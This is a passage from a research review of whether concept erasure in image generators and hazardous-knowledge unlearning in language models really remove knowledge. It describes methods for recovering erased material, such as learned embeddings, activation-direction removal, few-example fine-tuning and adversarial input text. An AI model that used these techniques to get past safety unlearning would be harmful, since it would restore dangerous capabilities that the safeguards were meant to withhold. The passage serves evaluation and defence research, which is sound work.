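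They also considered the opposite error, in which textual inversion puts a concept into a model that doesn't contain it. One control compared four film characters. Pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, the image collection they searched as a stand-in for the model's training data, while pictures of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 are rare or missing. Textual inversion worked much worse for the rare characters. For the other control, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except 0. Textual inversion worked worse for 0 in the model trained without it.

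These controls make it unlikely that a learned word can produce just any concept. But Pham and colleagues present the results as sample images without scores, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 57.9%. Worse results in the controls also don't mean that the learned words failed completely there.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues include two of the researchers who built ESD, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, and three who had shown how to get round it. In their 2025 paper, they propose that erasure can work in two ways. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the image, so the model avoids the concept when prompted for it but may still be able to draw it. Destruction-based removal makes images of the concept less likely, with or without a prompt. The prompt still steers towards the concept, but because images of it are now unlikely, the model produces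 something similar instead.

In the guidance formula from the first section, avoidance changes the term in brackets for a particular prompt, while destruction changes the unconditional prediction, which every picture depends on.

ESD's training adjusts only the predictions the model makes when the concept's name is in the prompt, so ESD can meet its target while the model still draws the concept as readily as before from other inputs. ESD can look as if it destroys the concept because its formula lowers the probability of images that show it.

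Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five of the methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, gradient ascent and a task-vector method. The other two, RECE and STEREO, were designed to resist recovery attacks. RECE repeats a UCE-style calculation, each time removing embeddings that could regenerate the concept. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them.

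Two of the tests, which the paper calls probes, search for an input that makes the erased model produce the concept. One uses textual inversion, and the other uses UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks for adversarial prompts. Another probe runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps on the original model and the rest on the erased model. A further probe adds extra random noise after every denoising step, so that the process explores more widely than usual. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row covers concepts nobody meant to erase, so high numbers are good there.

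| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Image unfinished after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Image unfinished after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
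| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when tested with an ordinary prompt. In the other tests, models treated with UCE or ESD-x readily produced the erased concept. ESD-u was harder to reverse by textual inversion than ESD-x, as one might expect, because ESD-u trains layers that the model uses for every prompt.

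RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well, with the concept appearing in 7.2% of images, but the rate was 36.5% when RECE was given an image that was only a tenth finished. STEREO resisted both kinds of input search and the extra noise. When the original model had run the first 5 steps, the concept appeared in only 3.2% of STEREO's images, but this rose to 21.2% after 10 steps. Someone who tested only with adversarial prompts, the usual test at the time, would have concluded that STEREO had removed the concept.

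The extra-noise probe is the only one that gives the model no hint of the concept beyond the original prompt. A sampler is the procedure that turns noise predictions into an image. The usual deterministic sampler almost never produced the erased concept, but a standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step produced it in 13% of pictures for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. The probe raised those rates further, and in some cases it recovered a church where both input searches had failed. The probe's results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran it several times per prompt and kept the picture that best matched the concept.

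Inpainting, in which the model fills in a masked part of a picture, gave a less clear result. The researchers masked the middle of a picture of the erased concept and left the rest visible. The task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier's scores were similar across the methods (61.7% to 69.1%, against 77.7% for the original model), but they covered the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. On a separate measure of how closely the masked area alone matched the concept's name, ESD-u scored slightly lower than gradient ascent (23.9 against 24.8), although gradient ascent had erased far more on nearly every other probe.

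The published version of the paper adds classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy, half-finished images and used it to steer each denoising step towards the concept. Papernotes' *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a third-party summary whose other figures match the researchers' own, gives recognition rates of 47.8% for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for the task vector, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Combining classifier guidance with extra noise raised the rate to 75.6% for UCE, close to the original model's usual rate, and to 20.3% for STEREO. Gradient ascent reached only 4.1%.

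Finally, the researchers strengthened each edit in steps and watched what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to converge on one nearby substitute, as expected if they destroy the concept. ESD produced varied pictures that resembled the model's output without a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a consistent substitute can be a misleading sign of destruction, because avoidance can also produce one.

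Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. However, the task-vector model behaved as if the concept had been destroyed when tested with textual inversion, and as if it were only being avoided when tested with inpainting and classifier guidance. A scale from avoidance to destruction therefore fits their results better than two separate groups of methods.

### The cost of resisting recovery

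The methods that made the erased concept hardest to recover also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in about 52% of pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for ESD, UCE and RECE. The task vector fell between these groups on both measures.

One explanation is that concepts share features, so removing one thoroughly also damages related ones. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken Edvard Munch, and say that the ideal result is often unclear. Some of the damage may therefore be inherent in erasing a concept.

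A less favourable explanation is that a model in poor general condition will fail every recovery test along with everything else. Similarly, a language model can score badly on WMDP because its activations are scrambled. The failures that Pham and colleagues saw in badly damaged models fit this explanation. General damage can't fully explain the gradient ascent results, however. That model still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time but completed unfinished pictures of the erased concept in at most 3.2% of cases, so something specific to that concept had changed. We can't tell from these figures whether the concept was removed or was suppressed in a way that no probe managed to undo.

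### Can a probe supply what it finds?

Every probe except the extra noise gives the model some information about the concept. A successful recovery is therefore evidence that the weights still hold the concept only if that information would not have been enough by itself to produce it.

A learned word holds very little information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it is an embedding of 768 numbers, which must work for every random starting point. But the example pictures used to learn it still influence the result. With the learned word, UCE's model drew recognisable garbage trucks in 89.6% of pictures, compared with 83.2% for the original model given the ordinary name. Raters also found the recovered styles more convincing than the original model's, and the nudity count exceeded the original's 99.75. An embedding fitted to examples describes a concept more precisely than its name does, so these scores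 partly measure the quality of the embedding.

The results for cassette players, however, suggest that a learned word could not give the model an ability it had never had. The classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the original model's pictures, and in at most 9.4% of the pictures that any erased model made with the learned word. But the classifier may be poor at recognising cassette players.

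An unfinished image from the original model contains much more information about the concept, since the rough layout is already there. The gradient ascent results are a partial check on this. That model received the same kind of unfinished images and seldom turned them into the concept, so the images alone were evidently not enough, at least for a model in that condition. A model trained from the start without the concept would be a better comparison, but these results include only one, the small control with film characters and digits.

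The extra-noise result is the one most likely to reveal something in the weights. Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the erased concept has a nonzero probability of reappearing, because random noise can carry the generation process into regions where the model still holds weak signals of the concept. But they assume that those signals exist, which is the point in dispute, so the measured rates are better evidence.

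At the other extreme, some probes supply nearly all the information needed to produce the picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that for every picture of an erased concept, the researchers could find many patterns of starting noise from which the erased model would produce the concept. They suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. But the starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can specify a particular picture in detail. Pham and colleagues describe earlier work that ran the denoising process backwards to find noise that reproduces a given real photograph. Recovering a picture this way shows that a tester can force it out of the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model still holds the concept.

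On the benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2026), nearly every object category reappeared in more than half of the pictures when the tester had the erased model's weights, even with an empty prompt or just the word "image". With an empty prompt, the starting noise alone has to specify the object, so this result doesn't settle what the weights encode. The test is still useful for finding out whether a determined user can get a picture of the erased object.

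### Reactivating individual features

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked inside the network instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as a texture or a kind of object. Jang's test, described earlier, amplified such features in image classifiers. Shi and colleagues adapted the approach to image generators and added stricter controls.

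They wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, for example with a cat in one and a dog in the other. They kept the cases in which the original model drew the target and the erased model did not, and trained the autoencoder on the original model's activations alone, so that the edit could not influence the features. Then they gave each feature the score

A × (1 − R)

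where A measures how strongly and consistently the feature responds to the concept in the original model, and R, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of that response that survives in the erased model. A high score marks a feature that used to signal the concept and has gone quiet.

From a few dozen of these features, with the values they took in the original model, the researchers built a fixed direction d. They added it to the erased model's activations h at every denoising step, with a strength α:

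h′ = h + αd

They left the prompt and the weights unchanged and used one direction for all prompts and random seeds. They tested it on scenes that had not been used to build the direction. As a control, they applied the same values to randomly chosen features. If any change of that size could make the model draw cats, the control should do so too.

The study covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, including SDErasure and MACE, which combines edits to the attention layers with small trained adapters. The table shows some of the results, again as the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the concept.

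| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 74 | 10 | 76 | 62 | 81 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Truck | 100 | 96 | 79 | 62 | 34 | 80 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 12 | 0 | 15 | not audited | not audited |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seurat | 84 | 94 | 55 | 78 | 91 | 81 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 25 |
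| Spider-Man | 100 | 24 | 4 | 55 | 3 | 33 |
| Nudity | 91 | 71 | 48 | 59 | 77 | not audited |

Random features rarely brought back more than a few per cent of these concepts. The main exception was bicycles after SDErasure, where random features succeeded 44% of the time, which makes the real direction's 81% much less impressive.

Erased objects and nudity often came back, especially after edits to the cross-attention layers, but most erased styles and copyrighted characters did not. Concepts again came back less with ESD-u than with ESD-x (10% against 74% for cats), which agrees with the textual-inversion results from Lu and colleagues.

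On Van Gogh, the two kinds of test gave very different results. Pham and colleagues' raters found that a learned word restored the artistic styles with all seven erasure methods, including ESD. Shi and colleagues' direction restored Van Gogh's style in only 12% of pictures after ESD-x. The measures differ, and the detector recognised his style in only 68% of the original model's pictures, but the more likely explanation is that the direction was a poor probe for this style. Shi and colleagues say that a null result applies only to the direction and strength they tried.

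Shi and colleagues' positive results also need some discounting. For each concept and method, their table gives the better result from two ways of choosing where in the network to intervene. Some of the pictures the detector counted had only the concept's textures or parts, not a complete object. And because both the autoencoder and the injected values come from the original model, the direction carries information about the target. Shi and colleagues accept that the erased model might put the concept together from this information. Their random control shows that not just any disturbance would work, but it can't rule out this possibility. Ruling it out would require adding the same direction to the activations of a model that had never seen cats.

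### Do newer methods change the picture?

RECE, STEREO, MACE and SDErasure all came after Pham and colleagues' survey, and the first two were built to resist recovery. Textual inversion brought the erased concept back in 6.3% of STEREO's pictures, compared with 65.9% of ESD-x's. But STEREO drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time, and the erased concept still came back when the original model handled the first fifth of image generation. SDErasure did no better than the 2023 methods in the feature test. After SDErasure, cats returned in 81% of pictures, the highest rate of any method in that study.

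In this work, only the gradient ascent results give strong reason to think that an edit removed a concept from the weights, and gradient ascent damaged the rest of the model so much that few developers would release it. There is good evidence that models keep concepts of objects and nudity after cross-attention edits, because several probes that supply different information all support that conclusion. The evidence is mixed for artistic styles, which optimised words recovered well but feature directions mostly did not.

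Nearly all of the evidence also comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Papernotes cautions that newer generators may behave differently, and the easiest form of avoidance may not be available in those without separate cross-attention layers, such as Flux.

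## Does a language model still hold hazardous knowledge after unlearning?

Researchers can check whether an image generator still holds a concept by prompting it and looking at the pictures. To check a language model for hazardous knowledge, they need questions with known answers, and a thorough set of questions about biological weapons would itself help anyone trying to build them. Li and colleagues designed the WMDP benchmark with this problem in mind, and much of the evidence about unlearning hazardous knowledge consists of scores on it.

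### What WMDP measures

A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP, including researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

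The writers first identified what knowledge an attacker would need at each step. Their questions fall between general science, which a model should keep, and information too sensitive to publish. A question may concern a precursor of the dangerous knowledge, a component of it, or something close to it. Experts flagged sensitive questions for deletion, two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the result against US export rules.

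Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, they used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

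The researchers also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety after unlearning. They note that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may do well by memorising. They add that multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would give timely, useful help to someone planning an attack.

### What the WMDP researchers claimed for RMU

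The table shows Li and colleagues' results for RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25%. MMLU again measures general knowledge.

| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
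| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. On Zephyr-7B, they compared RMU with three older methods, all of which did worse. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, only lowered the biology score to 43.8%, and it reduced the model's score on a benchmark of chat quality from 7.33 to 1.43.

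A model can hold knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, so Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of the network. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that RMU did more than hide the information superficially.

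Another test used an automated search for text that, when added to the prompt, would make Yi-34B answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. The researchers called this experiment qualitative, and it covered only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

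Their paper also contains the main reason for doubt. RMU changes only three layers, so they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They then took an unlearned version of Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was built, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset. Its cybersecurity score recovered. The paper's description gives the retain corpus as the source of the training text, but the caption of the graph gives the forget corpus. If it was the forget corpus, the training may simply have taught the material again.

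### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous questions, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and people regularly find prompts that get past the refusal. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it does.

They counted unlearning as a failure if even one method could recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by further training on data that has little or nothing to do with the erased knowledge. They used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and made two more versions of Zephyr-7B themselves. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, with an added term to protect other abilities. The other was a baseline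 for ordinary refusal training. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of safety training that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, to train the model to prefer refusing a hazardous question over choosing the correct option.

A model could score low just by declining to answer, so the researchers ignored what it wrote and took as its answer whichever option from A to D it gave the highest probability. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions. The researchers left cybersecurity out of the main results because the gap between the original and unlearned models on those questions was too small to give stable figures.

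| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading out intermediate layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adding text to the input | | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing certain activation directions | | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
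| Training on 10 retain-set examples | | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Refusal training did slightly better than either unlearning method on ordinary questions. The usual WMDP score therefore can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or has learned to avoid the right answer.

To read out the intermediate layers, researchers convert the activations partway through the network directly into word probabilities and check which answer option ranks highest. In the original model, the right answer became readable at layer 19. After RMU, even the most informative layer gave only 31.8% accuracy. The refusal-trained model leaked more, with 48.2% accuracy according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. This evidence agrees with the linear-probe results of Li and colleagues. Taken alone, it suggests that RMU really removes the knowledge and is clearly better than refusal training.

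The other tests suggest that the model still holds the knowledge. When Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from the activations, the RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the erased material, raised it to 61.6%. General ability barely changed in either case.

These results are compatible because the readout detects only answers that the network has already computed. RMU fills the activations with noise when the text looks hazardous, so the later layers do not compute an answer. The weights that would compute it are mostly unchanged, and they work again once the noise is gone. Finding nothing when probing the activations is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

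The direction test is stronger evidence than most of the recovery tests on image models, because the researchers removed directions from the model instead of adding information about the target. They removed the same directions for every question, so the test is very unlikely to have supplied the answers to more than a thousand questions. They calculated the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, but they also developed a version that doesn't need the original.

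The input test matters because it edited neither the weights nor the activations. The researchers needed a copy of the model to find the text they added, but that text then worked across many questions. The model could discuss the questions again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident, and the texts that raised the multiple-choice score most did not always restore fluent conversation. The score of 53.9% is therefore evidence that the model can pick out many right answers, but not that somebody could get useful help from it.

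Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, since both mainly obscure knowledge. The case is strong for RMU but less clear for NPO. Without further training, no test raised the NPO model's score above 46%, about halfway back to the original, and the researchers see signs of "deep unlearning" in it. NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by about six points, compared with one for RMU. In this respect NPO resembles the image methods that resisted recovery but damaged the model's other abilities. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because refusal training lowered the MMLU score by over eight points and was still easier to undo than NPO.

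Even the NPO version recovered fully after training on 1,000 examples from the retain set, as did the other two. A thousand passages of general biology might teach a model something relevant, so this is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning than the result with ten examples. The study tested only one model, with seven billion parameters. The researchers made two of the three versions themselves, so better-tuned versions of NPO or DPO might have behaved differently.

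### The Harry Potter case

An earlier promising result in language-model unlearning had failed in a similar way. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model. The paper reported that about one GPU-hour of further training had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content.

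In "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich decided against simply reversing the training objective, because most words in the books have nothing to do with Harry Potter. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word teaches the model to forget what usually follows "my name is". They needed to know what a model would predict if it had never been trained on the books.

To estimate this, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned towards Harry Potter even more. Any word that became likelier in this copy was probably specific to the books. With v for the scores a model gives to every possible next word, their generic prediction was

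v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where α sets the strength of the correction. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases peculiar to the books and suggest bland replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the altered text and trained it to make the same predictions when it saw the real text. The aim, they wrote, was to forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and not the name itself.

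The results looked convincing. The edited model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with a talking cat and a dragon, and its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most about two points. But Eldan and Russinovich cautioned that the technique might work less well on non-fiction or textbooks, which are closer to the material WMDP covers.

They also published the edited model, which Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The original evaluation had used a measure called Familiarity, in which GPT-4 judges how much a model's continuations of a text draw on the Harry Potter world. The edited model scored 77% lower than Llama 2. Lynch and colleagues suspected that this measure favored the method, because a high score requires words specific to the books, which the training had taught the model to avoid.

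On trivia questions with two options, the gap between the edited model and the original shrank greatly, and on short-answer trivia questions the edited model did slightly better. Linear probes could also extract the right answers to easy questions from the edited model as accurately as from Llama 2.

The editing did have an effect. The edited model's Familiarity stayed below the original's when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and prompts designed to get round safety training raised it only modestly. The editing also lowered Familiarity more than telling Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter did. But it made the model less familiar with English mythology and with the making of the films too. The model Lynch and colleagues studied had learned not to write Harry Potter text but still knew much of what is in the books.

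Probes detected retained knowledge in the Harry Potter model but not in the RMU model, even though both had kept much of what they were meant to unlearn. Someone who relied on probing because it had worked on the Harry Potter model would have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed the hazardous knowledge.

A follow-up paper, *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025), applied the same unlearning method to four models and searched for added text that would make them output knowledge they had retained. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each model produced at least one correct reference specific to the books.

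| Model | Original, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, ordinary prompts | Unlearned, with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 |

To and Le take this as a sign that the methods hide knowledge, and hide more of it in larger models. Task vectors, which they also tested, did worse on the larger models, and leakage on Llama 2 13B rose from 29.1% to 79.7%. There is some doubt about these results because they give no figures for the original models with added text. With the text, Llama 3.1 8B leaked more after unlearning than the original did without it, so part of the rise must come from the test. The search also steered the models towards replies on a magical theme, which may have produced some of the references. Eldan and Russinovich's method held up fairly well on Llama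 2 7B, the model they developed it for, where leakage was about a quarter of the original model's rate without added text. The trivia results are better evidence that the knowledge survived.

### Closed models and open models

Most of Li and colleagues' reply to the criticism of RMU was already in their WMDP paper. They meant the method for closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, so that an attacker sees only the model's words and their probabilities and can't touch the weights or activations. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, which could bring hazardous knowledge back, but the company can apply unlearning after the customer's training and before deploying the model. Li and colleagues say that their assumptions don't cover fine-tuning after unlearning. Łucki and colleagues concede this, and say that they assumed more access than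 RMU was designed to withstand.

The reply is a good point about practical risk. Someone with only a chat window can't remove activation directions, delete weights or train the model on ten examples. They could type the added input text, but Łucki and colleagues found theirs using a copy of the weights, and their results don't show whether anyone could find such text without one. Evidence about ordinary access is limited. Łucki and colleagues cite concurrent work by Doshi and Stickland, who used only prompts, but say in one place that it recovered moderate amounts of the knowledge and in another that it failed to.

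RMU probably makes attacks harder. The search that broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps still failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues caution that this kind of search generally does badly on noisy activations, so its failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. A company worried about casual misuse still benefits if an attack usually fails, whatever the reason.

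The reply is a much weaker defense of the scientific claim. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU does more than hide the information. That claim is about the model, regardless of who has access to it, so changing weights and activations is a fair test, and RMU failed it. They also claimed some benefit for open models, since unlearning before release would stop people from misusing a model "out of the box", but accepted that it would not prevent relearning. That benefit is small, because ten examples are enough to recover most of the score.

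Restricting unlearning to closed models also makes it less useful, because companies can already protect those models with screening and refusal training. If unlearning only works while the weights stay secret, it adds one more layer of defence, though that may be enough. Li and colleagues propose that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the full model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A company doing this only has to keep the knowledge from most people and can do so without destroying it.

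The evidence against RMU does not automatically apply to later methods. Łucki and colleagues thought noise was unsuitable for open models and that methods targeting the directions that carry harmful knowledge, perhaps combined with gradient ascent, were more promising. They also mention TAR, a technique from the same year for making safeguards harder to train away, which stopped some fine-tuning attacks and had no effect on others. To find out whether a later method removes knowledge, testers have to try to recover it by changing the model's weights and activations, because a low WMDP score can't settle the question. The evidence on RMU supports the 2026 judgement of Yoon, Jun and No that the WMDP work suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

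## How can recovered knowledge be told apart from newly learned knowledge?

When a tester trains an erased model further and the erased material comes back, the model may have kept it in its weights or learned it again from the new training. The recovery is only weak evidence that the model kept the material until the tester has ruled out relearning.

Not every test has done so. Lynch and colleagues retrained the edited Llama 2 on the first three Harry Potter books. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that those books directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that relearned versions of Stable Diffusion drew pictures much like the original model's, whichever method had erased the concept. The methods may have removed nothing, or the relearning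 may have been thorough enough to hide real differences between them.

Researchers have three main ways to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. They can retrain the unlearned model on data from which it could not learn the material, test it on facts missing from the retraining data, or give the same training to a model that never learned the material, for comparison.

### Harmless pictures

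People often fine-tune a published image generator for purposes of their own. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, imitated this with seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After each erasure, they trained the model for another 1,000 steps on pictures from the same broad category that left out the erased concepts:

- After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 pictures, 25 each of ten other celebrities.
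- After erasing cars, ships and birds, they trained on 40 pictures of eight other things, including trout, roses and lobsters.
- After erasing Iron Man, they trained on pictures of nine other characters, including Gandalf and Daffy Duck.
- After erasing hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, they used prompts whose pictures a safety classifier had never flagged.

The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which an automatic detector found the erased material, before and after this harmless training. SDD and EraseDiff work much like ESD, while SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept and retrain those.

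| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 | 54.7 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
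| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 40.3 | 84.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 31.9 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The clearest case is EraseDiff, which had erased the celebrities and objects almost perfectly before harmless training brought them back in 69.3% and 99.5% of pictures, respectively. SalUn's figures for objects mean much less, because it had hardly erased them. In a separate test on MACE with ten erased celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures raised recognition to 12%, and 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures raised it to 16%.

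Pictures of ten other people can't show a model what the hundred erased people look like, so the models must have kept much of what they knew about those faces. The pictures were harmless, but they were related to what had been erased. Training on named celebrities probably teaches the model to draw a particular person's face again when asked for a portrait, and this carries over to the names it was supposed to have lost.

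UCE barely changed on any task, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all of its weights rather than just small adapters. They conjecture that UCE resists retraining because it maps a celebrity's name directly to a broader idea such as "a person". However, Pham and colleagues' learned words brought celebrities back from a UCE model, so this resistance doesn't show that UCE removes the faces.

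Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, for a simplified diffusion model whose whole network is one matrix W. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions C, and assume that the erasure worked, so that W carries no signal along C. They then show that fine-tuning still pushes W along those directions, with a gradient component of at least

2 √(1 − α_t) · √γ

Here 1 − α_t reflects how much noise the picture contains at step t, and γ measures how much C overlaps with the directions that the fine-tuning data span. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever C overlaps with those directions.

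This does not explain the experiments very well. In the simplified model, the weights start with no component along C, so anything that appears there is new. If the proof describes real generators, a concept could begin to return after a perfect erasure, and its return would not show that the model had kept it. The guarantee is also narrower than the conclusion drawn from it, because γ is the smallest overlap among all the directions in the fine-tuning data and falls to zero if even one of them is unrelated to the concept.

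### Text that doesn't contain the answers

With a language model, a tester can check whether the training text contains the answer to a question. Hu and colleagues used this check to design relearning tests in which the training text alone was not enough to answer the questions.

In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter material and then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make it unlearn that material. They retrained the model on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and checked whether it could produce her name. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". They ran a similar test with TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model details about invented authors and then try to make it forget them. In both tests, the retrained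 model produced the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

To find out why this works, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise artificial lists of common first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. They retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. Retraining on the first half of a strongly learned pair had restored the second half.

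Among the other retraining texts, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. Without retraining, the figure was 0%. Gibberish can't teach anything about the pair, so the 9% is a rough measure of how much further training weakens the suppression regardless of content.

Their test on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They unlearned the WMDP subjects from Zephyr-7B, picked 15 questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. Then they asked the retrained model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10.

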